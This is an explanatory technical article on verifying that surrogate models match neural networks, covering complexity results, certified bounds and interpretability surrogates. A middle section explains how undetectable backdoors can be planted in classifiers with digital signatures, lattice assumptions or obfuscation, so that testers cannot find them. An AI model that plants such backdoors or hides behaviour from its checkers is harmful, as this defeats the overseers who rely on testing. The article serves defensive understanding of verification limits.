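These results apply when the number of inputs can grow without limit. With only a few inputs, an exact check may be feasible. Running *f* and *g* side by side and subtracting one output from the other gives a single network. If this network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. The 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, and the network is linear in each one. A computer can find the largest difference in each region and then take the largest of these.

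With ten inputs instead of two, the same 100 units can create about 19 trillion regions. In general, a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has at most about

n^((ℓ−1)d)

regions, where n is the number of units in each hidden layer. For a fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial in n, but the power rises quickly with both.

Some questions about networks can be answered much faster than by going through all the regions. One is whether a ReLU layer is *injective*, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. For a layer with m units and d-dimensional inputs, Froese, Grillo and Skutella reduced the main factor in the running time from m^d to (d + 1)^d. With 1,000 units and three-dimensional inputs, that factor falls from a billion to 64.

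Froese and colleagues (2026) show that a similar improvement is unlikely for checking a network's output. They translate the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another into the question of whether a two-layer network ever has a positive output. The number of network inputs, d, grows only in proportion to k. Researchers widely believe that the time needed to solve the graph problem grows as a power of the graph's size, and that this power must increase with k. If they are right, the exponent for networks must also depend on d. In *parameterised complexity*, the field that studies this kind of dependence, the two-layer problem is called W[1]-hard and the problem for ℓ layers W[ℓ−1]-hard. Higher levels are at least as hard as lower ones, and probably harder.

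Depth alone can make checking every input hard. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network that takes one number as input. Each layer can fold the number line in half, so 30 layers with a few units each can divide it into a billion pieces.

### What the loss of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Froese and colleagues (2026) also show that, if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) holds, the running time for a fixed number of layers must grow at least like n raised to some constant times d. Enumerating the regions would then be essentially optimal. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cm) steps on some formulas with m variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which requires only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

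In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and it also counts the satisfying assignments. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

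2^O(n log log n / √log n).

This is still far from polynomial. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 1.05n for 1,000 variables, n for 65,536 and 0.75n for 2^64.

| Result | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method decides whether *f* and *g* disagree | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| The input dimension can't leave the exponent | The graph problem above is hard | Stands, but with less support for the assumption |
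| Enumerating regions is essentially optimal | ETH | Has lost its support |
| Deciding whether a layer of m units is injective takes time exponential in m | ETH | Has lost its support |

The failure of ETH removes one reason to believe the second row's assumption, which ETH implies. The bounds in the last two rows may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. But the bounds now need a new argument, and a faster algorithm for either problem would no longer contradict a widely held hypothesis.

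The new algorithm also does not offer a faster way to check real networks. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Even a practical version of the algorithm might not help with networks. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The usual translation of a network has the same problem, because it adds variables for the intermediate results. A network that reads 40 bits and calculates 10,000 intermediate values would need a formula with more than 10,000 variables. Even if an algorithm cut the exponent to 1% of the number of variables, it would still take about 2^100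 steps, whereas trying every input would take 2^40 runs of the network.

### Disagreements hidden by cryptography

If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness implies that some networks are hard to check, but it doesn't identify one. Cryptography lets someone build a network that is hard for others to check while knowing the answer themselves.

To hide a disagreement, let *g* be a copy of *f* that gives a different answer only when 128 particular input bits match a random password. Suppose a tester can run both models but can't look inside them. Each query that misses the password produces agreement and rules out only one of the 2^128 possible passwords. A trillion queries therefore have about a 3 in 10^27 chance of finding a disagreement, however the tester chooses them. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

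*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of such a password. Anyone who can read the model's code can find it, and anyone who learns it can use it on every other input.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, deal with the second weakness by using *digital signatures*. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key is infeasible. In outline, the altered model treats part of the input as a signature on the rest and changes its answer if the signature is valid. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount,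 that guarantees approval.

The theorem applies to any classifier. Someone with the key can slightly change any input so that the altered model gives whatever answer they want. An efficient algorithm that doesn't have the key and can only query the original and altered models has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ. Seeing some of the changed inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

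Suppose the altered model is the network under test, and the surrogate matches the original exactly. Every query-based search then has practically no chance of finding a disagreement, even though almost every input has one nearby. A failed search therefore barely changes the odds of a match. Random sampling still gives a valid upper limit on p, because the signed inputs are extremely rare under D.

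### When the tester can see the weights

Someone who builds a surrogate often has the network's weights, which makes it harder to hide from them a disagreement between the surrogate and the network. Goldwasser and colleagues still show how to hide one for two kinds of model.

The first kind uses *random Fourier features*, which are randomly chosen waves that transform the input before it reaches a simple classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues run the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tamper only with the algorithm's random numbers. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. They have a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random units,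 which assumes that it is hard to find a large, fully connected group of points planted in a random graph.

In these theorems, unlike the one about queries, the tester sees a single model and has to decide whether it is clean. Suppose the tester efficiently builds a surrogate from the model and then runs an efficient search for disagreements between the two. If the search succeeded noticeably more often on altered models than on clean ones, the tester could use it to tell them apart, which the theorems rule out. The search's success or failure therefore provides practically no evidence about whether the model contains a backdoor.

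Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to networks from any training method, provided that the developer *obfuscates* the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods or training data. The proof assumes that a strong form of obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and consider it unlikely that anyone can hide a backdoor in this way for every training method without obfuscation.

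### Faster algorithms and cryptographic assumptions

Finding a secret key is in NP, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT could in principle weaken these constructions. Researchers began investigating this within days after ETH was refuted.

They concentrated on elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use. Forging these signatures by recovering the secret key means solving a problem called the *discrete logarithm*. A group in Bochum adapted the new technique to it. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the expected running time for a curve over a b-bit field is

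2^O(b/(log b)^¼),

while the best general methods before it took exponential time. Satoru Kanno examined a later version of the attack that uses no random numbers. Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, applied its steps to P-256, a widely used curve, and found that one step alone takes far more work than the conventional attack. Kanno concludes that there is no reason to lower the usual security estimate of about 2^128 operations, but doesn't rule out a faster version of the method.

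The backdoor in random Fourier features relies on a continuous version of *learning with errors*, the lattice problem of recovering a secret from slightly wrong equations. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, applies the SAT method to learning with errors. It obtains a subexponential running time for some kinds of noise, but the method starts to help only at sizes so large that the note gives no point where the attack would beat existing ones. Anthropic has also published quantum algorithms for a class of lattices, but Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that they do not break lattice-based cryptography.

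The hiding theorems require only that no polynomial-time attack exists. A subexponential attack doesn't contradict this, and someone who wants to hide a disagreement can counter it with a longer key. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, however, would let anyone who could see the weights find a hidden disagreement in polynomial time. A tester limited to queries would still have to guess the 128-bit password.

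### Networks from ordinary training

One could object that nobody trains networks to encode difficult formulas or forged signatures. Worst-case theorems rule out a polynomial-time method that works on every network, but not one that works on nearly all the networks people use.

Exact verifiers often split a set of inputs in two when a ReLU unit is on for part of it and off for the rest. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every unit, but Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it usually grows far more slowly in practice. Soltanalian writes that verification competitions show continuing progress, although some benchmarks are much harder than others. Comparing a surrogate with a network over a whole domain can also be much harder than checking small changes to a single image.

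Hard cases might also depend on weights that fit together exactly. If so, a little random noise in the weights would make them easy, and trained networks would probably be easy too. Similarly, the *simplex method* for linear programming can be extremely slow on contrived problems, but it is fast on average after small random changes to the numbers in any problem.

Soltanalian analysed exact verification of ReLU networks whose parameters are randomly perturbed. An adversary first picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time for every starting network unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which researchers consider very unlikely. The result holds even for networks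 with one hidden layer in which each unit has at most three inputs, and it doesn't assume the exponential time hypothesis.

The proof uses a stronger fact about 3-SAT. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied together from formulas in which every assignment fails at least 10% of the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the largest output of the four-unit construction is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them is m/60 away from each. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level the probability that it pushes the output across the threshold is at most e^(−m/8), or about 1 in 3,000 for 64 clauses. Checking the noisy network therefore still almost always shows which kind of formula it was built from.

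This removes one reason to expect trained networks to be easy to check, but it doesn't show that they are hard to check. Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem doesn't establish anything about typical trained networks. It covers weights that an adversary picks and random noise then shifts, whereas a trained network's weights come from training.

For a surrogate of an ordinary network, the more immediate concern is that detection power can fall after repeated repairs, even without any cryptography.

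Deliberate hiding matters more when the network comes from someone the tester doesn't trust. Suppose the tester sees an 80% chance that the surrogate matches and a 10% chance that someone has hidden a disagreement too well for any practical search to find. Even if searches rule out every other disagreement, the tester's confidence in a match can't rise above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If the chance of a hidden disagreement is only 0.1%, the limit is about 99.9%.

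Information about how the network was trained can therefore provide evidence that further searching can't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that clients supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Producing this proof currently takes the company considerably more computation than the training does. It also requires a standard training algorithm, so it is much less useful to a client who is paying for the company's expertise in designing one. Retraining the finished network slightly takes less computation but may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent.

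## Certified upper bounds on the worst disagreement

Given *f*, *g* and a set of inputs, a verifier can prove a *certified bound*, a number that |f(x) − g(x)| never exceeds on that set. Because the proof covers every input in the set, it also covers any disagreement that someone has hidden there.

Even a rough estimate of the worst-case disagreement is hard to compute, so verifiers often return a bound that is too high. A verifier is *sound* if its bounds are never too low. If someone has used cryptography to hide a disagreement, a sound verifier will probably run out of time or return a uselessly high bound, but it won't certify a match.

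### Bounding a difference by interval arithmetic

The verifier joins the two models into a *difference network*, which runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. It then passes the whole set of inputs through this network. At each layer, it calculates a set that contains every value that could occur there.

The simplest sets are intervals. Suppose each model has one unit, and x lies between −1 and 1:

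f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1), g(x) = ReLU(1.9x + 1).

Then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so f(x) lies between 0 and 3. In the same way, g(x) lies between 0 and 2.9. From these two ranges alone, f − g could be anything from −2.9 to 3, so the certified bound is 3.

The true worst-case disagreement is 0.1, at x = 1. The bound is 30 times too high because it combines the output of *f* at x = 1 with the output of *g* at x = −1, although both models always receive the same x.

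Splitting the set tightens the bound. If the verifier cuts the range of x into 20 equal pieces and bounds each one separately, the largest bound is 0.29. With 200 pieces it is 0.119. But for an image made of 3,072 numbers, halving every range once would create 2^3,072 pieces. Verifiers therefore split only where the bound is too loose, either by dividing an input's range or by treating a ReLU unit's on and off cases separately.

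According to Ladner and colleagues, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 verification competition that bounded each problem without splitting proved 544 properties. The winning verifier, which uses splitting, proved 1,982. The simple entry also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) acknowledges that loose bounds can make set propagation badly wrong, but reports that it works well in practice.

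### Tracking the difference directly

A *zonotope* is a set that keeps some of the dependencies between values that intervals lose. It represents each value as a fixed number plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, and several values can share an unknown. Before the ReLU step in the example, the two values are 1 + 2x and 1 + 1.9x, so subtracting the second from the first leaves only 0.1x.

The ReLU step is harder because each unit is on for some values of x and off for others. The verifier replaces ReLU with a straight line plus an error term. The two models get separate error terms, which can't cancel, and the bound on their difference is 0.79. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

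*Differential verification*, which Teuber and colleagues credit to Paulsen and colleagues, instead calculates a bound on the difference at every layer. Suppose a layer has weights W in *f* and V in *g*, and receives the values a in *f* and b in *g*. Apart from any difference in the constants that the layer adds, its outputs differ by

Wa − Vb = W(a − b) + (W − V)b.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second is small if the two models have similar weights. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. In the example, the values before ReLU differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

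| Method | Certified bound in the example |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 3 |
| Zonotopes with separate error terms | 0.79 |
| Tracking the difference | 0.1 |
| True worst-case disagreement | 0.1 |

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues combined this idea with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. They compared networks with *pruned* copies, which had some connections or units removed. On classifiers of handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved that the outputs stayed within the tolerance in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, the leading general-purpose verifier. However, α,β-CROWN found more disagreements (110 compared with 62), probably because its attacks are better.

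The advantage shrinks as the two sets of weights become less alike, and the method needs layers it can pair up. It therefore suits surrogates made by removing parts of the network, but not decision trees, which have no layers to pair with the network's.

Tracking the difference didn't help prove that two classifiers always choose the same label, and it slowed the proofs down. Where the network's top two labels are almost tied, a tiny difference in the scores can change the label. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same label only where the network is confident. If *f* gives a label a confidence of at least 90%, that label's score leads every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If each of *g*'s scores is certified to be within 1 of *f*'s, then *g* must choose the same label, because the lead can shrink by at most 2.

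This weaker requirement made it possible to cover larger regions. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such statements and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

### Sparse replacement layers in language models

Ladner and Althoff applied verification to surrogates that researchers already use to interpret language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is trained to reproduce the model's internal values at some layer using only a few active features. A *transcoder* is trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's multilayer perceptrons. The study covers GPT-2, two of Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and a small reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen.

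They first attacked the features. For each input, they listed the 20 strongest features before and after the attack, then measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. When the attack could use changes like those from replacing one word with a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder fell to 0.27 in the worst layer (eight or nine shared features). It fell to 0.05 (about two shared features) when the changes came from rephrasing whole sentences. GPT-2's transcoder was the most stable surrogate in the one-synonym test, with a worst-layer overlap of 0.70.

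A stable list of features doesn't show that the surrogate matches the model, because a surrogate whose strongest features never changed would have perfect overlap whatever the model computed. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the largest difference between the surrogate's output and the values it is supposed to reproduce.

For each sentence, they recorded the model's internal values at one word, for the original and its paraphrases, and took the smallest box containing them all. They then used a gradient attack with four restarts of 200 steps to search for the largest difference inside the box, which gave a lower bound on the worst case. For the upper bound, they tested whether a verifier could prove a limit, starting at 100 or more, and halved the limit after each success or doubled it after each failure. Once they had one limit that the verifier could prove and one that it couldn't,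 they narrowed the range between the two.

GPT-2's surrogates have 24,576 features but only 768 inputs and outputs. Because these surrogates have a single nonlinear layer, the verifier can combine the weights on either side of it into one small matrix, which reduces the computation for this step by a factor of about 32. The verifier took about 1.4 minutes per layer to process a typical sentence on a laptop.

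In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified bound for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1. The same kind of attack also produced changes of that size in GPT-2's own internal values. The bounds rose in later layers, arguably so far that the surrogates no longer allow meaningful interpretations. A loose verifier can't fully explain the increase, because the differences found by the attack rose too. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than sparse autoencoders, as expected given their harder task.

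### Training a surrogate to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the verifier's output set. The certified bound fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, which makes the surrogate easier to interpret.

The remaining bound was large. Its median was about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, even though the boxes typically let each internal value move by only about 0.7 in either direction. A separate experiment with fixed box sizes shows that the benefit also depended on the size of the box.

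| Allowed change in each internal value | Median certified bound, original | Median certified bound, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining almost tripled the bound for the smallest boxes. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the surrogate lost some accuracy on ordinary inputs and that its greater robustness could help little in boxes this small.

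Retraining helped much less with the features. To prove that a feature stays in the top 20, the verifier calculates the lowest value it can take in the box and checks that fewer than 20 other features could reach that value. The verifier could prove this for only two or three of the original top 20, though the others may stay there too. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to GPT-2's own sensitivity to paraphrases, which is plausible because even a perfect surrogate's features would have to change when the model's computation changes.

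### What the certificates cover

Each certificate covers one small box around one sentence, so a claim about sentences in general would still rest on random sampling. If 200 randomly drawn sentences all had certified bounds below the tolerance, the zero-failure bound would put the share of sentences without such a certificate at no more than about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A paraphrase that the researchers didn't generate could also fall outside its sentence's box.

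Each certificate also covers only one layer. A small error in one layer could grow as later layers process it, and no verifier can yet propagate a useful set of inputs through all of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately, then checking that every value a block can produce lies inside the box verified for the next block. They haven't achieved this, and report that their layer-6 boxes were about five times too small.

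### Reading an attack and a certificate together

If an attack finds a difference of L and a verifier certifies an upper bound of U on the same set, the worst-case disagreement lies between L and U. If U is within the tolerance, *f* and *g* match on the whole set, regardless of the search's detection power. If L exceeds the tolerance, they don't match. If the tolerance lies between L and U, these bounds don't determine whether they match.

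A narrow gap between L and U shows that the search came close to the true maximum. With L = 0.095 and U = 0.1, no other search could find a difference more than about 5% larger than L. A wide gap may come from a weak search or from a loose bound by the verifier. In the one-unit example, an attack easily finds the true maximum of 0.1, so the gap comes from the loose interval bound of 3.

The 20-bit pattern shows the opposite case. Suppose the network outputs 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, as in version B, and the surrogate always outputs 0. A search will almost certainly find no difference, while interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1, which is exactly the largest difference between the two.

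Now suppose the network also requires the first bit to have the opposite value. It can then never output 1, so the search's result of 0 is exact. Interval arithmetic still gives a bound of 1, because it treats the two contradictory requirements as if they applied to different bits. Both cases therefore give a search result of 0 and a bound of 1, although the models disagree only in the first.

More splitting can distinguish the two networks. If the verifier splits on the first bit, the contradictory network outputs 0 in both halves, so the bound falls to 0. For the original network, the verifier can discard the half with the wrong first bit, then the half with the wrong second bit, and so on. After 20 splits it reaches the pattern that the search couldn't find. The verifier can do this because it uses the network's weights, while the search uses only the outputs.

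Real cases are less clear. For the sparse autoencoder in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, Ladner and Althoff report these median bounds.

| Paraphrases used to build the box | Found by attack | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The ratio between the two grows from about 4 to about 10. This surrogate keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. In the largest boxes, for nearly every feature, the verifier couldn't determine whether that feature would be among the 32, so it had to allow for many combinations that may never occur. Ladner and Althoff attribute the wide gap mainly to this. But larger boxes are also harder to search, and a stronger attack would show how much of the gap is due to the search.

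### Circuits with a certified match

Researchers tested the circuits discussed earlier only on sampled inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier, α,β-CROWN, while building a circuit. Their algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. It accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the network's for every input in a small region around the chosen images. For comparison, they also ran the algorithm with a check on sampled inputs instead of the proof.

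| Images | Sampled circuits that match on the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits match the network on the whole region, because the algorithm removes a component only after proving that the circuit will still match. They have only a few more components than the sampled circuits, which suggests that sampling had removed a few that matter for nearby inputs. Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find.

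Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the activity that replaces the missing components. The verifier gives the circuit one input and uses a second to generate the replacement activity, which can come from anywhere in a continuous region. When they built circuits by setting the missing activity to zero or to its average, 33% to 63% passed this stricter test.

A certified circuit isn't necessarily the smallest one. Suppose a network combines three components by exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component outputs the bit y and the other two output the bit x. The two copies of x cancel, so the network outputs y. Removing any one component changes the output, so an algorithm that removes one component at a time keeps all three, although the component that outputs y would be enough.

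Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, mainly that the circuit must match for every input in a region and for all replacement activity from a region at least as large. Adding components then never breaks the match, and the algorithm ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

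These experiments used small image networks because bounds are harder to certify for larger ones. The 2026 competition shows that the difficulty depends on both the number of parameters and the number of inputs that can vary.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers, over all allowed states | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
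| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The controller problems cover the whole domain, which is what a surrogate ideally needs. The CIFAR-100 problems cover only small changes to individual images, though they exclude the easiest cases. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2's 124 million, but some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. One set of problems used vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, but these had at most 76,000 parameters.

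Most of the problems also involve a single network, whereas a difference network contains two models. The competition's old file format couldn't describe properties of several networks at once, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new format introduced in 2026 can. This should make it easier to compare verifiers on surrogates.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic and computers that round

Many verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round almost every result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A certificate about the exact formula could therefore be false for the program that people run, and someone could deliberately build a network to exploit this. The verifier also rounds, so its bounds may be slightly too low.

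An input that barely violates a property in one program may satisfy it in another that adds the same numbers in a different order. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the competition's fixed software setup makes the verdict on such an input reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right for every implementation.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and for the network's rounding errors by widening the sets to include them. PyRAT's developers state that their verifier, which came third in the competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They don't claim this for graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for large networks.

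A tester can also leave a margin for rounding error between the certified bound and the tolerance. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding normally changes the result of each operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. For a unit that adds up 3,072 weighted inputs, the total rounding error is at most about 0.02% of the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 10, the error is below 0.002. The tester has to track how these errors pass through every later layer, which may enlarge them, and do the same for the other model. If the total for both models is 0.002, a certified bound of 0.007 is enough for a tolerance of 0.01, but a bound of 0.009 is not.

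Ladner and Althoff used the proof checker Lean to confirm the steps they added to an existing verification method, but a correct formula can still give a slightly wrong answer when a program rounds. The competition's organisers eventually want verifiers to output complete proofs. An independent program could then check each proof with exact fractions, which would catch rounding errors in the verifier. The tester would still need a margin for rounding in *f* and *g* themselves.
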